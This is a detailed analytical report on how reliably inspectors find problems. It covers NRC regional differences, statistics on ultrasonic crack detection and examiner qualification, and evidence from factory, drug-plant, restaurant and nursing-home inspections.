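The NRC's wording left inspectors plenty of room to disagree. Under its *Examples of Minor Issues* (2023), they should normally treat a failure as minor if it had "insignificant safety or regulatory impact". In one example from the NRC (2019), a plant had tested ten air handling units after maintenance. Workers said they had completed every required test, but there was no record of an air flow test for two of the units. An inspector who trusts the workers may treat this as only a missing record, while a more sceptical one may be concerned that nobody can show the two units work.

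Regions also counted violations differently. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, when inspectors found several examples of the same violation, one region reported a single violation and listed the examples, while another reported each example as a separate violation.

A later audit, the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the NRC's Nuclear Power Reactor Inspection Issue Screening* (2021), found that staff followed the guidance on sorting issues. This is compatible with the regional gap, because two inspectors can follow the same vague guidance and reach different answers. The auditors also reviewed 142 violations that had severity levels instead of colours. Staff had entered 50 of them incorrectly in the inspection database, and 13 did not belong in that category.

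The sample included only issues that inspectors had recorded, so the auditors could not have used it to tell whether inspectors in one region were dismissing problems that those in another would have reported.

### The 2015 training and the gap since then

The NRC reports "notable consistency improvements" after its 2015 training on the reporting threshold, and says the gap between regions narrowed after peaking in 2013. Green findings fell at the same time, which suggests that the stricter regions started reporting fewer findings, rather than the lenient ones reporting more. If so, the training made inspectors more consistent without necessarily making their reports more complete.

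The NRC held this training only once, and staff say its effect has faded as inspectors have left. Turnover among junior resident inspectors was 34 percent in 2023. At that rate, more than half of a group would leave the post within two years. Inconsistent screening remained a concern in surveys and evaluations between 2015 and 2023.

The gap may not have narrowed much. Western plants had more than twice as many Green findings per plant as Southeastern ones from 2022 to 2024, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Terrible Thirteen*. The ratio was 2.2 from 2000 to 2012.

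The NRC and the Union of Concerned Scientists could both be right. The gap may have widened before 2013 and then returned to its earlier level. The NRC also charts total findings for each region, and the West now has only 22 percent of the country's plants, so its total could be close to that of a larger region even if its inspectors report far more findings per plant.

Three Western plants owned by Entergy (River Bend, Grand Gulf and Waterford) had a total of 150 Green findings in those three years. The Union of Concerned Scientists points to long-standing complaints about how Entergy runs its plants, but also acknowledges that Western inspectors may be tougher. Because all of Entergy's plants are in the same region, their counts don't show whether the plants are poorly run or the inspectors are strict. Constellation would make a better test because it owns plants in both the Midwest and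 the Northeast. If its Midwestern plants had many more findings than its Northeastern ones, ownership could not be the reason, though this would not explain the larger gap between the West and the Southeast.

The NRC does not appear to have published a comparison of findings per plant across its regions for 2025 or 2026. Anyone could make a rough one with the NRC's Findings Search, a public dashboard that sorts findings by region and year.

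The criteria adopted in 2026 leave less to judgement, which should make reporting more consistent. But inspectors will also have more freedom to choose what they examine, and NRC staff listed inconsistency between sites and regions as a possible drawback. Regions could therefore differ more in where they look for problems, even if they report them more consistently.

### Twenty-five years of findings

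The number of serious findings has fallen much more clearly than the number of Green ones. According to the NRC, inspectors reported about 70 percent fewer findings above Green per year from 2015 to 2024 than from 2000 to 2014. Planned inspection hours fell by only 7 percent between 2000 and early 2025, so less inspection time is unlikely to explain much of the decline.

NRC staff attribute much of the decline to plant modifications that made any given equipment failure less dangerous, so the decline does not show that plants make 70 percent fewer serious mistakes. The colour of a finding depends on how much the mistake raises the risk of an accident. If a plant installs a second backup pump, neglecting the first may lead to a Green finding instead of a White one. The public is safer, but the maintenance is no better and the inspector has noticed the same problem. Changes to the thresholds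 for security findings also caused some of the decline.

Performance indicators are better evidence that plants improved, because they do not depend on what inspectors notice. Plants report these figures, which include the number of unplanned shutdowns. The number of indicators worse than Green fell by 86 percent between the same two periods. GAO reported that by June 2025, 91 of the 94 operating reactors were in the NRC's best performance category.

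A plant can receive many Green findings and still be in that category. Grand Gulf received 27 in 2024 and Clinton, in Illinois, received two, yet both plants were in it. Some Green findings also sound fairly serious. At Quad Cities, workers miswired two portable emergency generators, leaving them unusable for eight months before anyone noticed.

The Union of Concerned Scientists wants the NRC to check whether a plant's total number of Green findings helps predict more serious problems later. Checking each region separately would also help explain the regional gap. If plants with many Green findings went on to have more serious problems in the Southeast but not in the West, many of the West's extra findings were probably trivial. If the relationship held equally well in both regions, Southeastern inspectors may have been missing or dismissing problems that mattered.

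The NRC also does not appear to have published any analysis of how findings change with inspectors' experience or turnover. It tracks some of the relevant information in its self-assessments. In one, it rated itself Green for having fully qualified inspectors and Yellow for the staffing of resident inspector posts. Comparing each plant's findings before and after a change of resident inspector would be a natural next step, since the plant, its owner and the region would stay the same.

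## Qualification by practical test: ultrasonic examiners and known cracks

Ultrasonic examiners look for cracks in the pipes, welds and vessels of nuclear plants. They work for the plants or their contractors, not for the NRC, and they qualify by finding cracks in test specimens. The organisers know where the cracks are, so they can count how many each candidate misses. Nobody can do this for an inspector at a working plant. NRC staff conservatively estimate that examiners who pass find about 75 to 85 percent of cracks under laboratory conditions. But screening out weak examiners probably explains only a small part of that rate, and examinations that followed qualified procedures have missed large flaws in plants.

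### How the test works

An examiner slides a probe over the metal. The probe sends in sound waves and picks up the echoes, which the examiner reads on a screen. Cracks reflect sound, but so do the edges and coarse grains of a weld. *Ultrasonic Inspection Reliability for Intergranular Stress Corrosion Cracks*, by Heasler, Taylor and colleagues, describes one spot on a pipe that 70 percent of the inspectors in a trial marked as suspicious. Half of those inspectors called it a crack. The researchers cut out the metal, found no crack, and concluded that sound scattering inside the weld had probably produced similar echoes.

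Section XI, Appendix VIII of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) code for these examinations requires a performance demonstration, a practical test on specimens whose flaws the candidate does not know. The requirement applies separately to the procedure, the equipment and the person, because a skilled examiner may find nothing if the probe sends sound in at the wrong angle, and a good procedure is little use to someone who cannot interpret the echoes. According to Olympus' *Description of the Performance Demonstration Initiative (PDI) program*, US utilities own the testing programme and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the power industry's research organisation, runs it.

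Candidates must find a minimum number of flaws and keep their false calls (reports of cracks in undamaged metal) below a limit. Without that limit, a candidate could pass by calling every specimen cracked, and a useless procedure could qualify and lead to unnecessary repairs.

The practical test is much closer to the real job than the oral boards that NRC inspectors face. But it mainly tests recognition, because someone else chooses the piece of metal the candidate examines.

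### Three trials on cracked pipes

The tests exist because ultrasonic examinations failed to detect cracks in large cooling pipes at the Nine Mile Point plant in New York. In 1982 and 1983 the NRC issued bulletins requiring examiners to demonstrate that they could find this type of crack, which grows along the boundaries between the metal's grains.

Researchers measured detection before and after the bulletins with "round robins", in which several teams examine the same specimens. EPRI ran an early one with five industry teams, using cracked and uncracked pipe from operating plants. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, ran two larger ones, in 1981–82 and 1985. It also took part in the Programme for the Inspection of Steel Components (PISC), an international effort that began in 1975. The first two phases used thick steel like that in reactor vessels. The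 third included stainless steel pipes, which 23 teams from the United States, Japan and western Europe examined in 1989–90.

PNNL's *A Comparison of Three Round Robin Studies on ISI Reliability* describes the chance of detecting a flaw with a logistic curve:

probability of detection = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₁ + β₂x))

Here x is the depth of the flaw in millimetres and e is about 2.718. β₁ sets the detection probability for a flaw with almost no depth, and β₂ sets how quickly that probability rises with depth. In the PISC trial β₁ was −0.31 and β₂ was 0.44, so for a flaw 5 mm deep the sum in the brackets is 1.89, which gives a detection probability of 87 percent. Each extra millimetre multiplies the odds of detection by about 1.55.

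| | US, 1981–82 | US, 1985 | PISC, 1989–90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6 teams | 15 inspectors | 23 teams |
| Flaws | 45 | 15 | 26 |
| β₁ | −1.54 | 0.10 | −0.31 |
| β₂ (per mm) | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Detection at 2 mm | 35% | 66% | 64% |
| Detection at 5 mm | 67% | 82% | 87% |
| Detection at 10 mm | 95% | 95% | 98% |

The percentages are calculated from the fitted values. PNNL's own summary gives more cautious figures of about 70 percent for a 5 mm flaw and 90 percent for a 10 mm flaw. The pipe walls were mostly 11 to 25 mm thick, so a 10 mm crack often extended about halfway through the wall.

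All of these figures are for good access, with the probe on the same side of the weld as the crack. In the 1985 trial, inspectors who had to send the sound through the weld did no better than chance. Access made a bigger difference than anything else the researchers varied.

### Better detection or a lower threshold

PNNL concluded that examiners became clearly better at finding cracks during the 1980s. However, it left out false calls because the trials had measured them differently, and taking false calls into account considerably changes the assessment of examiners' performance.

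Heasler and colleagues compared the two US trials on the specimens that both used. In 1981–82, before the new requirements, examiners detected 49 percent of the cracked sections and made false calls on 6 percent of the uncracked ones. In 1985, after training and testing, manual inspectors detected 65 percent and made false calls on 22 percent. Both rates rose by 16 percentage points. Inspectors had apparently become more willing to call an echo a crack, and Heasler and colleagues found no strong evidence that inspectors had become better at telling cracks from harmless echoes.

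The change in threshold may still have been an improvement, since a missed crack can lead to a leak while a false call may only require another examination. But when cracks are rare, most of the additional calls are false. If 10 of 1,000 sections are cracked, examiners making the same change would find one or two more cracks and make about 158 more false calls.

The threshold may also explain part of the good result in the PISC trial. The teams fell into two groups, 13 that detected more than average and 10 that detected much less. All but three of the better group recorded any echo above the background noise, whereas all but three of the other group recorded only stronger echoes. PNNL found no other difference in the teams' procedures that separated the groups as well. As with the gap between NRC regions, the less selective group can look more skilled in a simple count.

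Without false-call data, the curves are also unreliable for very shallow flaws. The 1985 curve gives an inspector a 52 percent chance of "detecting" a crack of zero depth.

### Inspectors who had passed and still missed most cracks

Nearly all the inspectors in the 1985 trial had passed the practical test then in use, which required them to find four cracks out of five. Twelve of the 15 used manual equipment and the other three used more advanced systems. They worked at a bench, on short lengths of pipe with welds ground smooth. The researchers suggested 45 minutes per specimen but let them take longer.

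With good access, the inspectors detected between 27 and 100 percent of the cracked sections. Their false-call rates ranged from zero to 54 percent. Only three of the 15 met the researchers' standard for good performance, which was at least 80 percent detection with at most 20 percent false calls. The results of the three worst inspectors did not differ significantly from guessing.

Each inspector examined only about a dozen cracked sections with good access, so the individual scores are imprecise. The true rate of the inspector who scored 27 percent could plausibly have been anywhere from 8 to 56 percent. But a statistical test showed that chance could not explain all the differences between inspectors.

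The best inspectors also made few false calls, so they weren't just calling more welds cracked. The researchers did not investigate what made them better, though the answer would have been useful for designing training.

Passing a four-of-five test therefore guaranteed very little. EPRI later raised the pass mark to eight cracks out of ten. Heasler and colleagues calculated that about 25 percent of the 1985 inspectors would have passed the harder test, and that those who passed would have detected 86 percent of cracks, compared with 67 percent for the whole group. Their false-call rate would also have been lower, at 14 percent. Although this was a calculation rather than a second trial, it suggests that a stricter test can help a lot when candidates differ widely in skill.

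### What ten cracks can show

Cumblidge and D'Agostino, in *Calculating Inspector Probability of Detection Using Performance Demonstration Program Pass Rates*, give the formula behind the pass marks. If a test has M cracks, the pass mark is C and the candidate detects each crack with probability p, then

chance of passing = the sum, for k from C to M, of [M! / (k! (M − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(M−k)

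Suppose an examiner must find at least 8 of 10 cracks to pass and normally detects 70 percent of cracks. The chance of finding exactly eight is 23.3 percent, exactly nine 12.1 percent and all ten 2.8 percent, so this examiner passes 38 percent of the time. An examiner who normally detects 90 percent passes 93 percent of the time.

The same formula gives the chance of passing under other pass marks, ignoring false calls:

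| Share of cracks the examiner normally detects | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 8 of 10 | 14 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19% | 3% | 5% | 6% |
| 70% | 53% | 17% | 38% | 61% |
| 90% | 92% | 59% | 93% | nearly 100% |

The designers of Appendix VIII rejected a four-of-five test because it passed too many poor examiners. The other three tests all fail someone who finds only half of the cracks, but they are much worse at separating a mediocre examiner from a good one. The five-of-five test fails most mediocre examiners, but also 41 percent of those who detect nine in ten cracks.

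Retakes weaken the test further, because candidates get up to three attempts a year. If they do not improve between attempts, a candidate who detects 70 percent of cracks has a 76 percent chance of passing at least once. For a candidate who detects 50 percent, the chance rises from 5 percent on a single attempt to about 16 percent over three.

Suppose that half of the candidates detect 70 percent of cracks and half detect 90 percent, so the average is 80 percent. If everyone gets one attempt at a test that requires finding at least eight of ten cracks, the average among those who pass is 84 percent. If everyone who fails retakes the test up to twice, that average falls to 81 percent, and more than four in ten of those who pass come from the weaker half.

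A longer test would better separate the weaker examiners from the better ones. With 40 cracks and a pass mark of 33, about 6 percent of the weaker group and 96 percent of the better group would pass. But cracked specimens are expensive and examining them takes time, so the designers settled for a test that mainly weeds out people with very poor detection. The same arithmetic applies to any short test with planted flaws, including flaws that researchers hide in AI models.

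### What pass rates reveal about examiners

The industry recorded how many people passed between 2011 and late 2014. These are the totals for six kinds of manual test, including requalifications:

| Attempt | Taken | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 420 | 240 | 57% |
| Second | 138 | 82 | 59% |
| Third | 28 | 25 | 89% |

Candidates who had already failed did slightly better the next time, when they should have done worse if the test were good at sorting strong examiners from weak ones. Some of them probably practised between attempts, and some of the weakest may have given up, since 42 of the 180 who failed the first time did not try again. But the figures also fit a simpler explanation, that most candidates were similarly skilled and many failures were bad luck.

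A pass rate alone is not enough to determine how skilled examiners are. If half of the candidates pass a test that requires finding eight of ten cracks, all of them may detect 74 percent of cracks, or half may detect every crack and the rest none. Retakes help to distinguish these cases, because 87.5 percent of candidates would pass within three attempts in the first case but only 50 percent in the second. For most tests the actual figure was around 80 percent or higher, although not everyone who failed tried again.

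Cumblidge and D'Agostino, who work for the NRC, used this reasoning to estimate that qualified examiners detect about 75 to 85 percent of cracks in a laboratory. The estimate is cautious because they attributed every failure to missed cracks, though some candidates must have failed for making too many false calls. It also depends on the assumption that most of the tests had ten cracks and a pass mark of eight.

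They then used the results for one type of stainless steel weld to model how much the test improves the group that passes. If the candidates were fairly similar in skill, the test raised average detection by about 1.5 percent. If a fifth of them were unskilled, finding only around half of the cracks, it raised the average by 4.8 percent, about the largest gain consistent with the pass rates.

This is probably the best estimate of what any nuclear qualification test adds by screening people out, and it is small. But much of the test's effect may come before anyone takes it, because employers have a good reason to train their examiners if unprepared ones are likely to fail. In the 1985 trial, only about a quarter of inspectors would have passed an eight-of-ten test, but 63 percent of new candidates passed the stainless steel test at the first attempt in 2011–14. Training for the test could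 explain some of that improvement, but so could better probes and procedures. The specimens were also different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Skill between tests

In November 1984, researchers at Pacific Northwest Laboratory (now PNNL) presented a draft of tougher rules to an ASME group. According to the laboratory's *Qualification process for ultrasonic testing in nuclear inservice inspection applications*, they recommended explicit requalification requirements, periodic training (annual, for example) and a national system instead of one run by each employer. The industry did get a national test, but only one Appendix VIII qualification, for stress corrosion cracks in stainless steel, requires examiners to repeat the test, which they must do every three years.

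In 2011–14, 57 percent of experienced examiners passed a manual requalification test at the first attempt, compared with 63 percent of new candidates. EPRI reported the same average for requalification in an earlier study and noted that NRC staff had questioned whether examiners stayed proficient for three years.

The NRC's later analysis is more reassuring. Pass rates for new and returning examiners are similar, so examiners seem to keep their skill but not improve. A failed requalification is also weak evidence that someone's recent work was poor, because an examiner who detects 80 percent of cracks will fail a test that requires finding eight of ten about one time in three by chance. Still, examiners should improve over three years of work. They may not do so partly because they rarely learn in the field whether they were right, since few welds contain cracks and nobody cuts open the ones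 an examiner has called sound.

EPRI responded to the low pass rates by developing a training session for examiners immediately before the test. It hoped that better results would discourage the NRC from adding tests, and perhaps allow fewer of them. Better results after such a session would be a poor reason to reduce testing. A session the day before might restore an examiner's skill, so passing might not show how well that person had worked over the previous three years. To measure how skill decays, EPRI would need to test some examiners without preparation, at different times after they qualified.

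### North Anna and other misses in the field

In early 2012, examiners checked a weld on a steam generator at the North Anna plant in Virginia and missed several cracks that ran along the pipe. The cracks were discovered only because water leaked out when workers began machining the outside of the weld before reinforcing it. According to PNNL's *Evaluation of Manual Ultrasonic Examinations Applied to Detect Flaws* (2012), two cracks went all the way through the metal. Another ultrasonic examination found five cracks in total.

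The part had an unusual taper on the outside. PNNL's *Final Assessment of Manual Ultrasonic Examinations Applied to Detect Flaws* (2014) explains that none of the industry's blind test specimens had that shape, so the plant's owner used a site-specific qualification. Cumblidge (2013), in *Notable Failures in Nondestructive Testing*, reports that the manual probes used to search for these cracks had not gone through the blind test. Their sound beams were more than ten degrees off the specified angle. They could not get a strong echo even from the end of the plant's own practice block, which should have been a warning. Some probes looked almost identical but worked properly in only one direction.

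People disagree about whether this counts as a failure of the qualification system. An industry group at EPRI said the examinations were performed according to Appendix VIII, while Cumblidge listed the case under techniques that had not been properly qualified. They may disagree partly about whether a plant's own mock-up can adequately replace a blind test. At North Anna, it apparently did not, at least with those probes.

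The plant's own investigation attributed the misses to inadequate training and oversight. But the case is weak evidence of how well the examiners would have done with suitable equipment. Someone who detects 80 percent of cracks would miss five in a row only about once in 3,000 times, if each miss were independent. Cumblidge calculated that the detection rate must have been nearer 13 percent, which gives about an even chance of missing all five. The misses were probably not independent, because the same unsuitable probes would have weakened the echoes from all five cracks.

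At the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, examiners used a qualified procedure badly and missed cracks in two welds. The cracks probably existed by 1999, but an examination that year, before the plant used a qualified procedure, also missed them. In 2005, examiners followed a qualified procedure but used an unsuitable couplant, the substance that carries sound from the probe into the metal. The scan was poor, and nobody repeated it or reported the faint evidence of cracks it contained. When examiners found the cracks in 2007, each was about six inches long and the deeper one went 74 percent of the way through the wall.

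A third case, at Diablo Canyon, is more troubling for the qualification system because there is no sign that anyone broke the rules. In 2008 examiners used a qualified procedure to check new layers of weld metal but missed several flaws, including one that ran almost all the way around the pipe. The flaws were slightly tilted and returned only weak echoes to a beam aimed straight down. Examiners found them in 2013 with a probe that sent sound in at many angles. More practice with the older procedure might not have helped much.

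Researchers cannot calculate a detection rate for the field from a collection of failures, and plants have too few cracks for them to measure one directly. Cumblidge concluded that qualified procedures are highly reliable when examiners use them properly, and that reliability falls sharply when examiners deviate from them. That seems plausible, but the evidence that the procedures are highly reliable when used properly comes mainly from laboratories.

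### Practice, working conditions and second readers

After North Anna, the industry added more than classroom training. An EPRI presentation on the NRC's website lists hands-on practice, briefings before each job, closer oversight, a process for site-specific mock-ups, and guidance on team scanning, in which one person moves the probe while another reads the screen. In *Technical Basis for Nondestructive Examination Experience Requirements*, EPRI separately studied how much experience examiners need, to support changes to the training rules in Appendix VII of the code.

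Sanquist, Morrow and colleagues reviewed missed flaws and interviewed examiners over a five-year research programme at PNNL and the NRC. They concluded that organisational, group, environmental, task and individual factors combine to affect reliability. The interviews can identify likely causes, but they cannot show how many more cracks examiners would find if an employer fixed one of them.

In a related study for the NRC, PNNL linked working conditions to errors made by examiners who analysed recorded ultrasonic data at the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina. The researchers suggested giving the examiners a quiet room, letting them finish each interpretation without interruption and training them more in recognising crack-like signals. Only the training would change what an examiner knows, and a qualification test in a calm laboratory would not show whether an employer had made the other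 two changes.

They also suggested having two people read the data independently. In theory, if each reader detects 70 percent of cracks and their misses are independent, two readers together detect 91 percent (1 − 0.3²) and three detect 97 percent.

The round robins suggest that the real gain from a second reader is often smaller, because some cracks are hard for everyone. PNNL estimated that two flaws of the same depth could easily have detection rates of 20 and 80 percent. It illustrated this with the results of ten PISC teams on 15 flaws. Eight of the flaws were found by no team and four by every team that examined them, so a second team could have made a difference on only the other three. A second reader should be more useful at a plant like Shearon Harris, where the first reader may have been distracted, than at North Anna, where the probes probably returned too little signal for anyone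 to read.

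## Training, experience and detection in other kinds of inspection

Nobody appears to have published a large statistical study linking nuclear inspectors' qualifications to what they find. Researchers have done such studies of factory, drug plant and restaurant inspectors. Their results suggest that courses in specific skills and recent practice can change what inspectors report. It also matters whether inspectors are independent of the company and whether they are new to the site. There is little sign that longer formal education matters.

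### The missing nuclear study

The closest attempt is Feinstein's *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (1989), which used data from over 1,000 NRC inspections to model how often violations occurred, allowing for those that inspectors failed to detect. An inspector who reports few violations at plants where others report many is probably missing some or being more lenient. Feinstein studied how detection rates varied among inspectors, but his summary of the paper mentions no measure of their training or qualification.

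*An Evaluation of Decision Variability in Two Nuclear Power Regulatory Processes* (2026) compared experienced NRC managers' responses to the same written cases. The managers mostly agreed on what kind of inspection should follow an event, but 13 of them differed substantially in the colours they assigned to findings. The study did not explain this variation and, like the NRC's earlier tabletop exercise, did not test detection.

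The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) has worked on inspector qualification for decades. According to its *Working Group on Inspection Practices (WGIP)* page, the group started in 1990 to help regulators exchange experience, held a workshop on qualification and training in 1992, and issued qualification guidelines in 1994. In September 2025 another NEA group was drafting a questionnaire on inspector training, according to a trip report by two Taiwanese nuclear officials, 施 and 熊 (2025). This work helps regulators compare their programmes, but none of it seems to compare what differently qualified inspectors find.

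A lack of data is probably not the reason. An NRC analysis of resident inspector staffing from 1994 to 2002 recorded how long residents had worked since qualifying, and researchers could have matched those figures to inspection reports.

Evidence from other fields is therefore the best available. Like nuclear inspectors, factory auditors and drug inspectors spend a short time at a complicated site, compare it with a long list of rules, and depend on records that the owner keeps. But most of the studies count violations, and those counts are as ambiguous as the NRC's counts of findings.

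### Courses in specific skills

Many large brands have auditing companies check whether their suppliers obey rules on child labour, wages, working hours and safety. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 such audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all carried out by one company between 2004 and 2009. They compared different audits of the same factory, so auditors did not appear better at finding violations merely because they visited worse factories. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

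Audit teams reported about 2 percent more violations for each additional course their best-trained member had taken. The courses taught skills such as interpreting national labour law and spotting manipulated payrolls. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine courses would report about one more violation per audit than a team whose best-trained member had taken two.

Other kinds of training, including training on the protocols of certification schemes and training that brands gave on their own programmes, made no detectable difference. Teams that included someone with a graduate degree did not report significantly more violations either, but only 13 percent of teams had such a member, so the study could have missed a small effect.

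The auditing company did not assign courses at random, so the auditors who took more of them may have been keener to begin with. The company told Short and colleagues that it formed teams based on language, availability and the need for a qualified lead auditor, which makes it less likely that the best-trained auditors were sent wherever violations were expected. But nobody checked whether the extra violations were real, or whether trained auditors noticed more problems or just recorded more.

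The results from US drug plants are less clear. In *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, an early version of a paper published in 2011, Macher, Mayo and Nickerson studied 14,162 Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections of 3,753 plants between 1990 and 2003. They looked at whether each inspection led to "official action", the most serious of three outcomes, and which of five main drug courses the investigator had taken.

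| Course | Change in the chance of official action |
|---|---|
| Industrial sterilisation | Up 26 percentage points |
| Pre-approval inspections | Down 22 points (weak evidence) |
| Manufacturing of active ingredients | Down 33 points |
| Basic and advanced drug schools | No clear effect reported |

These effects look too large for single courses, so their direction is more informative than their size. The courses seem unlikely to have made investigators worse, even where the effects are negative. Investigators who understand how a plant makes an active ingredient may stop objecting to harmless things. The FDA may also have sent people with that training to better-run plants. Macher and colleagues tried to rule this out by adjusting for individual plants, but software limits let them do so only for the 337 most inspected ones.

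If the first explanation is right, training improved inspections while reducing the number of findings, as the NRC's training on its reporting threshold may also have done. A regulator that judged its courses by that number would keep the sterilisation course and might cancel the other two, which could be a mistake.

The two general drug schools are the closest of the five to a basic qualification, and they are the only two without a clear effect. This fits the factory audits, where the useful courses taught particular skills. But it is weak evidence against general training, because most investigators may need the basics before they can benefit from a specialised course.

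### Years on the job and recent practice

Experience could raise or lower the number of findings. Managers of factory auditors told Short and colleagues that experienced auditors learn tricks, such as how to tell that a factory employs children even when none are present. But older research on government inspectors suggests that new inspectors cite every violation they find because they lack the confidence to decide which are trivial.

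In the factory audits, the gains from experience were larger than any loss from growing discretion, at least for several years. A calculation from the rounded published coefficients suggests that teams whose longest-serving member had five years at the company reported about 20 percent more violations than teams whose longest-serving member had one year. Those four extra years went with about as many additional violations as nine more courses. The increase with experience levelled off at around nine years.

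At drug plants, recent practice mattered more than older practice. Investigators who had done ten inspections in the previous 12 months were 20 percentage points more likely to call for official action than those who had done five, and those who had done 15 were 24 points more likely. Inspections done 12 to 24 months earlier had no clear positive effect. Macher and colleagues suggest that investigators may forget what they do not use.

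Another possible explanation is that the FDA gives more inspections to its toughest or most capable investigators, in which case a busy year is a sign of skill rather than its cause. The study partly addressed this by adjusting for fixed differences between the most active investigators, but an investigator may also have had a busy year because the FDA was dealing with many troubled plants.

Still, this result is worrying for small inspection specialities. Under the NRC's 2026 schedule, a qualified cybersecurity inspector will take part in about 1.6 cybersecurity inspections a year, well below the rate for even the least active group in the drug-plant comparison. The comparison is rough, because cybersecurity inspections may be longer than those at drug plants and the inspectors can practise related skills elsewhere.

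### Fresh eyes

Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, used Florida restaurant inspection data from 2003 to 2010 to test whether it helps to send a new inspector. Inspectors who were new to a restaurant reported 12.7 to 17.5 percent more violations than a repeat inspector did on a second visit. The gap was larger when the previous inspector had been there more often. The new inspectors were not necessarily new to the job, so the result is not evidence that inexperience helps.

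Jin and Lee attribute part of the difference to fresher eyes and part to inspectors' different tastes and strictness. Restaurants will probably fix whatever the last inspector complained about, so a new inspector who cares about different rules will find more violations without being more alert. In that case, the gain from changing inspectors comes from variety.

The effect was smaller in the factory audits, where teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4 percent fewer violations. One reason may be that nearly two-thirds of the audits had at least two auditors, so a team with a returning auditor often had someone new as well.

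Short and colleagues also had to separate the effect of an auditor returning to a factory from the effect of the factory improving between audits. On average, auditors found 0.9 fewer violations in a factory's second audit than in its first, and 2.8 fewer in its fourth. Returning auditors only see factories that have been audited before, so without an adjustment for this they would look much more lenient than they are.

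Violation counts cannot show whether a repeat inspector missed anything important. In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) instead looked at what happened after an inspection, matching 4,767 FDA inspections of medical device plants from 2000 to 2006 with 2,863 product recalls. If an inspector overlooks a fault in how a plant makes pacemakers, for example, the plant may later have to recall some of them.

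The risk of a later recall was 21 percent higher after an investigator's second visit to a plant, and 57 percent higher after the third, than after the first. Inspection outcomes also predicted future recalls less reliably as the investigator got to know the plant.

The online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* indicates that investigators who returned were apparently no less likely to call for official action. A researcher who looked only at serious inspection outcomes could therefore have concluded that repeat visits did no harm. The estimate is imprecise, but it illustrates why later failures can be a better measure of inspection quality than a count of findings.

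Recalls are an imperfect measure too, because plants have some say over when to recall a product, and a good inspector may prompt a recall that would otherwise not have happened. The FDA may also have sent the same investigators back to riskier plants. Ball and colleagues found that neither earlier inspection outcomes nor recent recalls predicted which plants got a repeat investigator, although plants with the most strictly reviewed devices were more likely to get one. The figure for third visits is based on only 171 inspections.

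The appendix shows that the higher risk comes from the roughly three-quarters of repeat visits that directly followed the same investigator's previous one. When someone else had inspected the plant in between, the returning investigator's visit was associated with a roughly 40 percent lower risk of recall, which complicates the case against familiarity. That is a surprisingly large effect from only 423 visits, so it may partly reflect differences between plants. But it makes sense that knowing a plant helps an inspector, and that a colleague's visit keeps both the inspector and the plant's staff alert.

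Experience at other plants had little or no effect on recalls in most versions of the analysis. In the version that compared each investigator with themselves over time, each additional inspection elsewhere was associated with about 1 percent less recall risk. Over 20 inspections, that would add up to nearly 20 percent, so the small effect per inspection does not mean that general experience is worthless.

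Ball and colleagues proposed that the FDA rotate its investigators, and estimated that this would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20 percent, for an extra $800,000 in travel, according to INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017). That is $8,000 per recall, which would be a bargain if repeat visits by the same investigator cause the additional recalls. Rotation would probably be worth trying even if repeat visits cause only a tenth of those recalls.

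### Inspecting the same place twice

Sending a second team soon after the first is a more direct way to measure what inspectors miss. The US government does this with nursing homes. State surveyors inspect the homes under federal rules and must pass the national Surveyor Minimum Qualifications Test before they may survey independently. Federal teams then re-inspect a small share of the homes within two months.

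If the two teams work independently, their results can be used to estimate how many problems neither of them found:

problems present ≈ (found by first team × found by second team) / found by both

Suppose the state team finds 12 problems, the federal team finds 10, and six are on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20 problems. Together the teams found 16, so about four remain undiscovered. The state team found six of the 10 problems that the federal team later confirmed, so its detection rate is 60 percent. This rate combines coverage, recognition and recording, so it does not show at which of these steps the team missed the other 40 percent.

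This works even if the federal team misses some problems, as long as its misses are unrelated to the state team's. If some problems are hard for everyone to find, as some cracks were for ultrasonic examiners, the lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too optimistic. A home may also develop new problems or fix old ones between the visits, and the federal team may be stricter.

In a 2008 report, GAO reviewed these re-inspections for fiscal years 2002 to 2007. In about 15 percent of them, the federal team found that state surveyors had failed to cite at least one serious deficiency, meaning one that had harmed residents or put them in immediate jeopardy. In about 70 percent, they had missed at least one less serious deficiency with the potential for more than minimal harm.

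These are shares of inspections, not of problems. Some homes may have had no serious deficiencies to miss, so the 15 percent figure does not mean that surveyors caught the other 85 percent of serious problems. If only 30 percent of homes had a serious deficiency, surveyors would have missed at least one in half of those homes.

GAO also found large differences between states. In nine states, surveyors had missed serious deficiencies in at least a quarter of the re-inspected homes, while in seven states federal teams found no such misses. All of these states used the same qualifying test, so, as with the NRC's regions, a shared credential evidently did not produce uniform results, although some of the spread was probably chance. A state with 20 re-inspections and a true miss rate of 15 percent would show no misses about 4 percent of the time and five or more about 17 percent of the time.

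Federal observers who accompanied state surveyors pointed to weak investigative skills and difficulty putting evidence together. In a 2009 follow-up, GAO asked surveyors and the heads of state agencies why surveyors understated problems, and many blamed staff shortages and inadequate training. High turnover also left agencies with many inexperienced staff. These explanations are plausible but mostly opinions. GAO could have tested them more directly by comparing the experience of surveyors who missed serious deficiencies with that of surveyors who did not.

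The NRC could try something similar for a few inspections a year by sending a second team that had not seen the first team's notes. If it mixed recently qualified inspectors with experienced ones, it could begin to measure whether one group misses more problems than the other.

### Who pays the inspector

Inspectors may also see a problem and have a reason not to report it. In the factory audits, teams reported 8 percent fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand did. This difference is about as large as the effect of four training courses. The brands nearly always decided who paid, so it is unlikely that the difference arose because well-run factories chose to pay for their own audits.

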